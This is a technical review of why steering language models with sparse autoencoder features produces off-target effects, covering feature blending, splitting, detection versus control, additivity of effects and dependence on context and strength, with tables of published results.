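The blending in the toy cases grew with the correlation between concepts. If it were the main cause of off-target effects, steering should have worked well when the SAE's training data had little correlation, and worse as the correlation increased. The template experiments by Mueller and colleagues tested this by varying the correlation between science and positive sentiment, and found similar patterns at 0.1 and 0.9. These are the mean selectivities in the published version:

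| SAE | Pythia-70M: 0.1, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B: 0.1, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84, 0.53 | 0.45, 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29, 0.50 | 0.37, 0.36 |

Only the Top-K SAE on Pythia-70M became clearly less selective, and the one on Gemma-2-2B became more selective. These averages could hide damage to the one correlated pair. But steering already had widespread off-target effects at the 0.1 setting, where all the concepts were uncorrelated or nearly so. Correlations between the labelled concepts in the SAE's training data therefore can't be their main cause.

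Features could still be impure in several ways. Composite features can form even when concepts are uncorrelated. The SAEs also had to represent individual words, which remained correlated with concepts throughout. In this grammar, "sorcerer" always belongs to the fantasy domain, so a feature for that word could absorb the domain. Hedging may also matter much more in ordinary text, where almost everything is correlated with something, than it did here.

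The blending could also be in the language model itself, which may link science with the passive voice. Mueller and colleagues varied only the SAEs' training data. Shi and colleagues point out that, in general, a merged feature is an error only if the model keeps the concepts apart; otherwise, the SAE is describing the model correctly. To tell whether the blending comes from the model or the SAE, researchers would have to train language models on texts with different correlations and then train SAEs on each model.

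The detection results are some evidence against hedging and composite features. Hedging distorts the encoder as well as the decoder, and a composite feature helps to predict both of its concepts, so both problems should lower disentanglement scores. The SAEs in the template experiments scored high, although the score may overstate disentanglement in large dictionaries. Absorption is harder to detect this way, because the specific feature's encoder can be clean while its decoder direction contains a second concept. But absorption only happens when one concept implies another, and no tense implies a grammatical voice.

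The ReLU SAEs, which have about half their features active at once, are less selective than the Top-K SAEs in all four comparisons in the table. This pattern does fit the explanation that too many active features cause blending. However, the difference nearly disappeared at the lower correlation when Mueller and colleagues chose features by their influence on the probe, so the difference may have more to do with which features they picked.

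### What splitting can explain

Splitting explains weak effects better than off-target ones. Suppose a single past-tense feature would move the past tense by 10, but the SAE has split it into ten features that each move the past tense by 1 and affect nothing else. Steering with one of them then has a tenth of the effect, but its selectivity is still perfect because it has no off-target effects. Independence can suffer, though, because one feature no longer controls the past tense. If the other nine had their own labels, such as "irregular verbs", and their own rows in the steering matrix, the concept's independence would be only 1/9.

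In the scores of Mueller and colleagues, those nine features would have no rows, so they could not lower independence directly. Splitting could still lower it by making the chosen feature weak, because a weaker push lowers the concept's independence but not the feature's selectivity. (The independence of the other concepts goes up, so the average may not fall.)

Splitting lowers selectivity only if the pieces also contain another concept, as "blue square" does, and that concept is on the list. This is why Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be weak but selective. They instead found widespread off-target effects, which need another explanation. Splitting may still be a good reason not to steer with only one feature, since *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better results from combining features with similar representations.

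## Does a feature that detects a concept also control it?

Even a feature that represents exactly one concept might not steer it. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it, so the label describes how the SAE's encoder responds to input. The effect of steering depends on the feature's decoder direction and how later layers process it. An accurate label for what a feature detects can therefore be wrong about what happens when someone increases its activation.

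### How detection and control can come apart

In the three-dimensional example from the first section, the past-tense feature has the decoder direction (1, 0, 0), but its encoder computes $x_1 - 0.75\,x_2$. The negative weight serves only to cancel out positive sentiment, which overlaps with the past tense. More generally, Jørgensen and Hansen point out that a good detector's weights partly reflect what it has to ignore, so the decoder direction is a better candidate for the concept itself.

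The decoder direction can also fail to steer the model, because it affects the output only if later layers use it. Suppose past-tense sentences, and only those, raise the third number in the activation, but no later layer uses that number. A feature for the third number would detect the past tense perfectly, but amplifying it would not change the model's output.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, describe a possible real case of a feature that detects a concept without controlling the related behaviour. They asked a version of Gemma-2-2B about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and found an SAE feature that fired on 88% of the invented names and on none of the real ones. Amplifying the feature up to 50 times did not increase how often the model declined to answer. However, they also found a single direction (not an SAE feature)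 that both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting.

The failure is less surprising if we treat "this name is unfamiliar" and "I should decline to answer" as two concepts. The feature detected the first, but the experiment tested whether it controlled the second. It might have controlled something else that nobody measured.

### Input features and output features

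Arad and colleagues use two scores to separate features that reflect the input from features that affect the output. Both scores rely on a list of 20 tokens for each feature, which they get by treating the decoder direction $d_i$ as if it were the model's final activation:

$$\ell(d_i) = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

Here LN is the model's last normalisation step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final activation into a logit for every token. The list contains the 20 tokens with the highest logits. This technique is called the logit lens.

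For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and note the token where it fires most in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens and $L$ is the list, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified. They find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

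$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Gemma's vocabulary size $|V|$ is about 256,000, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token near the top. The output score is therefore roughly the highest probability that steering gives to any token on the list.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has a list of variants of "primary". It fires on that word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. At high strength, it makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has a list of variants of "hair", an input score of 0, and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying this feature makes the model continue "She saw a" by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess.

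Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Most features scored near zero on at least one of the two. The study doesn't report the percentage of exceptions, but one of them, a feature for "contact", made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Features with high input scores often promoted words that commonly accompany the top word on their list, which makes them less suitable for steering.

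The two scores are rarely both high, which shows that the words a feature fires on usually differ from the words it promotes. This is weaker evidence that detecting a concept and controlling it require different features. A feature that fires on "peanut" and promotes "butter" has an input score of 0, yet it could be a perfect detector of peanuts. Late in the model, the activation at each position has to produce the next token, so a useful feature there might fire just before "hair" and then make "hair" likely. That feature arguably both detects and controls the concept.

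### Removing features with low output scores

To test whether the output score predicts good steering, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens of text. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features that scored below 0.01 cut about 60% of them and raised the average by about 0.4, while removing the same number at random had no significant effect. Filtering by output score also raised the average among late-layer features alone, which was about 0.8 before filtering.

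This test is partly circular, since the output score and the count use the same list of tokens. AxBench is a better test because a language model judges whether the reply contains a separately labelled concept. The table shows overall ratings (out of 2) for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench study | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
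| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, original study | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original study | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original study. But relative to their own unfiltered rerun, the rating with the filter was 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and only 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The rest of the reported improvement comes from other differences between the two studies, possibly including the choice of instructions and the judge.

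The filtered rating also covers only concepts whose features passed the filter, while LoRA and prompting had to handle all of them. Filtering alone can produce good results. In a related method from *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), randomly picked candidates that passed the filter beat a standard baseline in five of the seven settings where any passed.

One way to account for this is to measure how the rating changes as the filter discards more concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) did this for 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. It compared the output score with a new method, in which a language model judges descriptions of what makes a feature fire and what the feature does to the output. The area under the curve was 30.5% larger for the new method than for the output score, and 23.2% larger than with no filter. If both percentages refer to the same area, the output score did about 6%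 worse than no filter.

Late layers are not necessarily the best place to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering needed more force in deeper layers. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of runs at layer 20 failed to reach the required effect at any strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

If features that detect a concept also controlled it, SAEs whose features are easier to explain should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026). They trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

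The interpretability test had a language model describe a feature from examples, then use the description to predict which of 14 new passages would activate it. The steering test, AxBench, used the same descriptions as target concepts. Each SAE's scores were averages over 100 features.

Kendall's rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores of the 90 SAEs was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear correlation among those with 520 or more active features.

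Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the output. They amplified each feature and measured the change in the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. They kept features with large changes, whether the model became more confident or less. This raised the average steering score more than selecting by output score did:

| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
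|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Choosing instead the most interpretable 10% of features lowered the score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen.

After selection by confidence, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. (The first version, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), gave −0.07, but that was the correlation with the percentage improvement from selection, not with the steering score itself.)

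Some of this drop may be an artefact of noise, which weakens correlations. The score after selection is the best result from several sets of features, some of them very small, so it is noisier than an average over 100 features.

Vague descriptions are another problem. A feature described as "the symbol 'pi' in mathematical expressions" had perfect interpretability but a steering score of 0. One described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts" had an interpretability of only 0.57 but a steering score of 1.32. Almost any sentence contains words for actions, so a judge could find the second concept in text that steering had barely changed. Such a description doesn't predict well when the feature fires, but steered text can easily match it, which would make interpretability and steering look less related than they are.

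### Good detectors that also steer

Jørgensen and Hansen, who chose features mainly by how well their firing matched topic tags, found a closer link between detection and control. They also filtered the features by output score, but steering got only modestly worse when they dropped that filter. Their chosen features still steered better than random ones when both groups kept the automatic labels from a public database. Better labels therefore can't fully explain the improvement, and matching a topic well seems to be some evidence that a feature can steer.

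The results may differ so much from those of Arad and colleagues because the two studies tested different kinds of concept. A post about baseball stays on baseball, so the words that make a baseball feature fire resemble the words likely to come next. But the word "primary" is usually followed by a different word. A feature that detects a concept may therefore be more likely to control it when the concept is a topic than when it is a single word, though neither study compared topics with single words directly.

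### A stronger effect is not a more selective one

Selecting features by their effect on the output usually makes steering stronger, but the scores used for selection don't penalise side effects. Suppose feature A raises the log-odds of its target by 2 and of one unrelated concept by 0.5, while feature B raises them by 6 and 3. B is three times as strong but half as selective, since its effect on the target is twice its effect on the unrelated concept, compared with four times for A. A filter for strong effects would rank B higher, and AxBench might too, since it doesn't check for other concepts.

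The output score can also be low for a feature that is good at controlling a concept such as tense. Such a feature could make hundreds of past-tense verbs five times as likely without making any one of them very likely.

The most direct evidence on selectivity is the rerun by Mueller and colleagues, in which features chosen for their influence on the output had larger effects but were slightly less selective. Stronger features might still have a benefit, because the rerun used similar steering coefficients, and a stronger feature can be steered with a smaller coefficient, which might do less damage to fluency. But if the side effects shrink in proportion to the intended effect, a smaller coefficient leaves selectivity unchanged. A fairer test would adjust each feature's coefficient until the feature moved its target by the same amount, and then compare the side effects.

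The difference between detecting a concept and controlling it is a good explanation for features that do nothing when amplified, or that do something their label doesn't mention. In principle, it could also explain low selectivity. A feature that detects the past tense but mainly controls something else would have a small intended effect and large off-target effects.

In the template experiments, however, most features did raise the concept they detected. A mismatch between detection and control would explain why a feature lacks its intended effect, but not why a feature that has the intended effect also has so many other effects.

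## How can steering effects add up exactly and still spill over?

A feature can have a clean decoder direction and raise the concept it detects, yet still change other concepts if the layers after the SAE turn a push along that direction into several effects. This explanation also fits two results from the template experiments of Mueller and colleagues. Steering one feature usually changed many concepts, yet steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. If the off-target effects came from features interfering with one another, the combined effect should have differed from that sum.

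### From a push to its effects

Let $g_j(x)$ be any later quantity that depends on the activation $x$, such as a last-layer probe's log-odds for concept $j$. Steering adds $c\,d_i$ to $x$, where $c$ is the steering coefficient and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. For a small enough push, $g_j$ changes along a nearly straight line:

$$g_j(x + c\,d_i) - g_j(x) \approx c\,\nabla g_j(x) \cdot d_i$$

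The gradient $\nabla g_j(x)$ is the direction that raises concept $j$ fastest. Its dot product with the decoder direction $d_i$ is large if the two point mostly the same way, and zero if they are perpendicular. Steering with feature $i$ therefore moves every concept whose gradient is not perpendicular to $d_i$. SAE training does nothing to make them perpendicular, because its loss does not depend on the later layers that shape the gradients.

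For two features, the same approximation gives

$$g_j(x + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2) - g_j(x) \approx c_1\,\nabla g_j(x) \cdot d_1 + c_2\,\nabla g_j(x) \cdot d_2$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the two separate effects, so effects add up wherever the approximation holds, no matter how many concepts each feature moves.

Here is an example with two features whose decoder directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, are at right angles. The gradient of concept A is $(1, 0.5)$ and the gradient of concept B is $(0.5, 1)$. With a coefficient of 1, steering has these effects:

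| | Change in concept A | Change in concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering feature 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steering feature 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Steering both | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The effects add up exactly, but each feature moves the other concept half as far as it moves its own. With eight such off-target values, selectivity would be 0.25, close to the averages for the ReLU SAEs in the template experiments.

Perfectly selective pushes do exist in this example. Adding $(1, -0.5)$ raises A by 0.75 and leaves B unchanged, and adding $(-0.5, 1)$ raises B by 0.75 and leaves A unchanged. No single feature in the dictionary points in either direction, but turning feature 1 up by 1 and feature 2 down by 0.5 produces the first push. The two selective directions are 143 degrees apart, so training an SAE to have perpendicular decoder directions would not find them. Mueller and colleagues raise a similar worry about methods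 that optimise for perpendicular features.

### What additivity does and does not show

Mueller and colleagues describe disjoint features as ones that "affect non-overlapping subspaces" and have no interaction terms. They conclude that most pairs of features "operate over disjoint subspaces", but their experiment tests only for interactions. It can't establish that the subspaces are disjoint, because features can overlap without interacting. In an extreme case, two identical copies of one feature overlap completely, but if the later layers respond linearly, steering both has exactly twice the effect of steering one, so the pair passes the test.

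To fail, a pair needs an interaction, which for moderate pushes is approximately

$$c_1 c_2\; d_1^{\top} H_j\, d_2$$

Here $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g_j$, which describes how a push in one direction changes the sensitivity to a push in another. Selectivity depends on the gradients, while disjointness depends on the second derivatives, so we can infer little about one from a good score on the other. The near-perfect sums show that the later layers added little interaction for the pairs and strengths in the experiment, but they are weaker evidence about the features themselves.

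The theory behind the test has the same limitation. Xu and colleagues call two perturbations separable if they act on different hidden variables, and prove that the changes in log-probability add up when the perturbations are separable. Their introduction describes the result as "if and only if", but the theorem doesn't prove the converse. Given the theorem's other assumptions, changes that don't add up rule out separability, but perturbations whose changes do add up may still not be separable.

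The theorem also covers the probability of every possible observation, such as every possible microscope image of a cell. Mueller and colleagues instead check a probe's log-odds for one concept at a time. Two features could have additive effects on those log-odds and still interact in other parts of the model's output.

Some additivity may also come from the way language models are built. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a steering vector added in a middle layer reaches the last layer unchanged, along with whatever the later layers added in response. The unchanged part shifts a linear probe's output in exact proportion to the vector's size. If that part is much larger than the response, the effects will add up almost perfectly even if the features interact heavily in the later layers.

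A simple check is to take the dot product of each decoder direction with each probe's weights and compare the results with the steering matrix. A close match would mean that the off-target effects come mostly from overlap between the SAE's and the probes' directions, and little from the layers in between. The published results don't separate these two sources.

None of this undermines the main practical conclusion of Mueller and colleagues, that features can have additive effects without being selective. The two-concept example shows how this can happen. Mueller and colleagues also conclude that features can operate in separate spaces without being selective. The example shows this is possible too, because its decoder directions are perpendicular, but the experiment did not test it.

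### Straight lines and many connections

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), a study of how features in one dictionary affect features in the next, hints at a similar combination of simple responses and widespread effects. The researchers studied MLPs, the blocks in a language model that process the activation at each position separately. They trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, each with 32 features active at a time. For every pair of active input and output features, they calculated how much the output feature changes per unit change in the input feature. This is the dot product from the approximation above, with an output feature as the later quantity.

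With ordinary SAEs, the connections were dense, so changing one input feature tends to change many output features. Another test, run mainly on SAEs trained to have fewer connections, checked whether output features respond linearly to single input features. With those SAEs, in an MLP of Pythia-410M, lowering an input feature by 1 changed the output feature almost exactly as its slope predicted for 97.7% of pairs. This was a substantial change, since the median value of an active input feature was 2.5. Linear responses were noticeably less common with ordinary SAEs.

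Even if the response to each feature alone is a straight line, the effects of several features may not add up. For example, the product of two features is a straight line in each when the other is fixed, but the effect of changing both is not generally the sum of their separate effects. The study also covers only one MLP at a time, whereas a steering change in the middle of a model passes through many MLPs and attention blocks. The study is therefore only suggestive evidence that each of an ordinary feature's many effects is simple.

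### Predicting side effects before steering

If the local approximation is right, it should be possible to predict which features will have many side effects. A feature should change a later feature noticeably whenever its decoder direction lies far enough along that later feature's gradient. Duan uses this argument to motivate a set of cheap predictors, which stand in for the gradients and require no steering:

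- Decoder crowding is the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary.
- The direct effect on the logits is what the decoder direction would do to the model's output if it skipped all the remaining layers. Duan summarises it mainly by its length.
- Other predictors include the length of the feature's encoder vector, how often the feature fires, and which other features fire with it.

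Duan then steered 300 features in each of four models and compared the results with the predictors. The table shows the strongest single predictor of side effects or stability in each model. (Stability is how consistently a feature's effect on the logits points the same way in different texts.)

| Model | Strongest predictor | What it predicted | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Decoder crowding | Number of later features changed | 0.466 |
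| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on the logits | Number of later features changed | 0.391 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of the encoder vector | Stability | 0.350 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct effect on the logits | Number of later features changed | 0.464 |

The GPT-2-small result fits the approximation well, since a direction with many close neighbours is likely to overlap with the gradients of many later features. But crowding does not always predict how many later features change. In Pythia-70M, a predictor using only the geometry of the encoder and decoder could barely predict this number, with a correlation of 0.09 on held-out features.

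The correlations with the number of later features changed may also arise partly because features with a large direct effect on the logits had stronger effects overall. This number is a raw count, whereas collateral spread divides it by the size of the effect on the logits. In Llama-3.1-8B, decoder directions differ in length, so adding each one once pushes some features harder than others. The length of the direct effect on the logits had a correlation of 0.672 with the size of the total effect.

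But strength can't be the whole explanation. When Duan combined all the predictors except those based on how strongly a feature fires, the predictions for Llama correlated at 0.474 with collateral spread itself.

### Screening features

Duan also tested whether the predictors could help choose cleaner features. For each model, Duan fitted a regression on one set of features to predict a score that rises with stability and falls with collateral spread. Duan then ranked other features by their predicted scores, picked 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking, and steered them on new texts.

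| Model | Collateral spread: predicted clean, predicted messy | Absolute stability: predicted clean, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 3.49, 4.01 | 0.610, 0.538 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.68, 0.71 (not significant) | 0.879, 0.803 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.433, 0.450 | 0.174, 0.214 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.209, 0.281 | 0.220, 0.212 (not significant) |

GPT-2-small was the only model in which the predicted-clean features were better on both measures. Their collateral spread was 13% lower than that of the predicted-messy features at a strength of 1, but the difference was no longer significant at a strength of 2. Llama had the largest improvement in collateral spread, at 26%. When Duan switched to a Llama SAE with four times as many features, the improvement shrank to about 15% and was not significant. With only 25 features per group, it is hard to tell whether the screening really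 works worse in the larger dictionary.

These results moderately support the idea that side effects depend on where a decoder direction points relative to what the later layers respond to, but they do not test it directly. Duan calls the approximation "motivational only" and did not compare the actual gradients with the measured changes. Duan also measured side effects as changes in later SAE features, some of which may belong to the intended concept.

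### Crowded features can be easier to steer

*Look Before You Steer* found that crowding has an advantage, since crowded features generally needed smaller coefficients than isolated ones to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. The relationship was strongest in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the rank correlation between crowding and the smallest sufficient coefficient was −0.546. It was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.266 or closer to zero. Qwen3-8B was an exception. Its crowded features were more likely never to produce the ten-point increase, and among the features that did, crowding made no difference to the coefficient needed.

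The proposed explanation is that the features' decoder directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing by 10 along one also pushes by 3 along the other. If the neighbouring feature also promotes refusal, this overlap helps the model reach the threshold with a smaller push. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average direction of the selected refusal features as those of hard-to-steer features.

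The study left off-target effects to future work, so whether crowded features are less selective is still open. They may have larger side effects at a given coefficient but need a smaller coefficient to produce the same intended effect. Suppose that, per unit of coefficient, a crowded feature raises the log-odds of refusal by 2 and of an unrelated concept by 0.6, while an isolated feature raises them by 1 and 0.4. At the same coefficient, the crowded feature has the larger side effect. But if we double the isolated feature's coefficient so that both features raise the log-odds of refusal by 2, the isolated feature's side effect is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the crowded one.

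Overlap between decoder directions also matters differently in steering than in ordinary text. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap alone is a poor measure of interference, because two features interfere in a reconstruction only when they fire together. They define effective interference as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\; \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]$$

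The expectation is the average product of the two features' activations. If the features never fire together, both the expectation and their effective interference are zero, however much their directions overlap.

This is a sensible measure of interference in ordinary text, but steering can expose overlap that ordinary text does not. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.4 and never fire together, so their effective interference is zero. Pushing the activation by 10 along the first direction still moves it by 4 along the second, which affects any later layer that uses the second direction. An SAE can therefore have little interference in normal use but large off-target effects during steering.

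### Are the concepts linked in the model?

Some off-target effects may reflect well-founded connections that the model has learned, such as the possible link between science writing and the passive voice. Costa and Tolooshams cite evidence that overlap between directions can also be meaningful, as with the days of the week, which some models represent in a circle. In such cases, a perfectly selective feature would misrepresent how the model works.

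Mueller and colleagues think the SAEs are the more likely cause in their experiments, because the probes performed at chance on the other concepts. For example, the voice probe was not noticeably more likely to classify a sentence as passive when the sentence was about science. If steering only reproduced the effect of real science content, it should not have changed the voice probe's output either.

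This is a good argument against the linked-concepts explanation at ordinary strengths. It is weaker when steering pushes a feature to five times its maximum, which can magnify a link too small to affect the probe's accuracy. The template sentences also make the voice explicit, so a model doesn't have to infer it from the topic. A link between science and the passive could matter much more when the model is about to write a new sentence.

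### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would compare an SAE feature with the change that the concept itself causes in the model's activations. The template grammar makes this fairly easy. For example, researchers could take many pairs of sentences that differ only in tense, such as "The scientist celebrates the findings" and "The scientist celebrated the findings", subtract the present-tense activation from the past-tense one, and average the differences. They would then steer a new set of sentences with this natural direction and, in a separate run, with the SAE's past-tense direction, at strengths that raise the log-odds of the past tense equally.

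If steering with the SAE direction changed sentiment, domain and voice but steering with the natural direction did not, the SAE would be the cause of the spillover. If both directions changed them by similar amounts, the cause would be either links between attributes in the model itself or the strength of the steering. Repeating the test at the size of the natural difference would help to separate these two causes, because a real link should still have an effect at that size. Random directions of the same length would serve as a control.

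Tense suits this test because the two sentences can have nearly the same words in the same positions. Voice and domain are harder, since changing the voice moves the subject and object, and changing the domain replaces much of the vocabulary. The natural direction for either concept would include those changes too.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a similar design for a different purpose. It compares function vectors, which are directions that prompt a model to perform a particular task, with the natural difference between the model's activations on correct and shuffled versions of the same prompt. One comparison rescales the natural difference to the length of the function vector, and another rescales the function vector to the length of the natural difference. The controls are a function vector for another task and a random direction. Applying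 this design to SAE features and measuring all 11 concept values would provide the missing comparison.

Another approach is to keep the language model fixed and change only the SAEs. If the model's own links caused all the spreading, a new dictionary should not reduce it much. Farnik and colleagues did something close to this by adding a penalty on the connections between their input and output features:

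$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial f^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial f^{\text{in}}_j} \right|$$

Here $k$ is the number of active features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a moderate penalty, the new SAEs had far fewer strong connections than ordinary SAEs. They reconstructed the activations only slightly less accurately, and their features were about as easy to interpret. The penalty also reduced the connections much more in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the sparser connections reflect something the models learned.

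This is evidence that ordinary SAEs spread effects more widely than the model requires. But Farnik and colleagues retrained both dictionaries, so some of the improvement may come from dividing the MLP's output into different features, without any change in how the input features affect labelled concepts. They also used small Pythia models and did not test steering. A stronger test would retrain only the SAE used for steering, keep the same probes for the four concepts, and check whether selectivity improves.

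## Does a feature's effect depend on context, strength and the other features steered?

In the straight-line approximation, $c\,\nabla g_j(x) \cdot d_i$, the gradient depends on the activation $x$, so a feature's effect can change from one text to another. The approximation holds only for small pushes, so a larger coefficient could change the kind of effect as well as its size. It also leaves out interactions, so a feature could behave differently when other features are steered at the same time. If context, strength or interactions matter much, a selectivity score measured on one set of texts, at one strength, with one feature at a time, may not hold under other conditions.

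### The same feature in different texts

Hoang and colleagues tested the effect of context in Gemma-2-2B, using up to 64 texts in which a given feature was active. For each text, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction, ran it again with that feature removed, and recorded the change in the next-token logits. If the feature had one fixed effect on the output, all these changes would point in the same direction.

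To check this, they scaled each change to length 1, giving vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and averaged the dot products of all the pairs:

$$\text{ray concentration} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

The score is 1 if all the changes point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. If four of eight changes point one way and the other four point exactly the opposite way, it is −0.14. Hoang and colleagues said that a feature had one consistent direction only if its score was at least 0.80. This is a strict standard because the changes must have an average cosine of about 0.9 with their mean direction to meet it.

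They expected the answer to depend on what a feature does. A value-like feature is tied to the same information wherever it fires, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed a phrase the last time the phrase appeared. The value-like features came from RAVEL's country task. The pointer-like features were those that fired on at least 90% of the examples in a task such as copying, looking up labels or translating words.

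| Features | Tested | One direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, Top-K | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

(The pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task that selected it. A few value-like features had other patterns, such as two opposite directions.)

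Even among value-like features, at most 1.2% had one consistent direction. We should expect pointer-like features to lack one, because a feature that helps the model copy a word has to raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Such features can still matter. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them together from the Top-K SAE, accuracy on the label task fell from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine randomly chosen features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

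The unclassified features all scored below the 0.80 threshold, but so would a feature that scored 0.7, even though its effects point broadly the same way. The table therefore doesn't show that most features have erratic effects. Another 5,185 value-like features from the ReLU SAE alone had too few usable effects to test.

Removing a feature takes away what was already there, in texts where the feature is active, while steering usually adds a much larger amount, often in texts where the feature is inactive. A very large push might have a more uniform effect across texts, because it can outweigh the rest of the activation. The "contact" feature that made Gemma write "lenses" over and over may be an example.

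Hoang and colleagues studied only one model and one layer, whereas Duan's stability scores come from adding features in four models. Absolute stability was low in Gemma-2-2B, which agrees with the removal results, but high in Pythia-70M. Context therefore seems to matter much more in some models than in others.

### A consistent effect on the writing

Both of these studies compare changes in logits, which can vary even when the effect on a concept is stable. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines the generated text instead. The researchers steered features in Gemma-3-4B at plus and minus twice each feature's peak activation, using prompts that had the model answer as an assistant, play a role or tell a story. A language model then described how the text had changed for each of the six combinations of prompt type and sign.

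About half of the 529 features that passed filtering had a recognisable effect in at least four of the six combinations. Some made the writing more vivid, for example, and others gave it a childlike tone or introduced a subject such as animals or heavy machinery. The rest included features that affected only structure, such as paragraphing, and "indistinct" ones whose effects differed between combinations or were too faint to classify.

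This suggests that a feature can have a stable effect on tone or subject even if its effect on the next token keeps changing. The result isn't an estimate for typical features, because Danilov and colleagues started with tens of thousands of features and kept only those with a clear effect in at least two combinations.

Some of their features had a consistent effect, but whether it appeared depended on which part of the conversation was steered. Three features in layer 9 made the model drop a role mid-conversation and comment on how it would play the part, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message. Steering the same feature only while the model wrote its reply did not have this effect.

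### The same feature at different strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered three chat models with the same features at several coefficients. They scaled each decoder direction to length 1, so the coefficient is the length of the added vector. In Gemma-2-2B-it, activations at the steered layer had an average length of 772. They labelled one of this model's features "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires when the model explains that it is an AI without human experiences. They asked the model three introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and collected 12 answers to each question at every coefficient.

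| Coefficient | Contains a disclaimer | Uses a "we" voice | Flagged as broken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| +100 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% |

At −200, every answer used a collective "we", as in "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". The feature's label does not suggest this effect. The answers were fluent, and their vocabulary was almost as varied as without steering.

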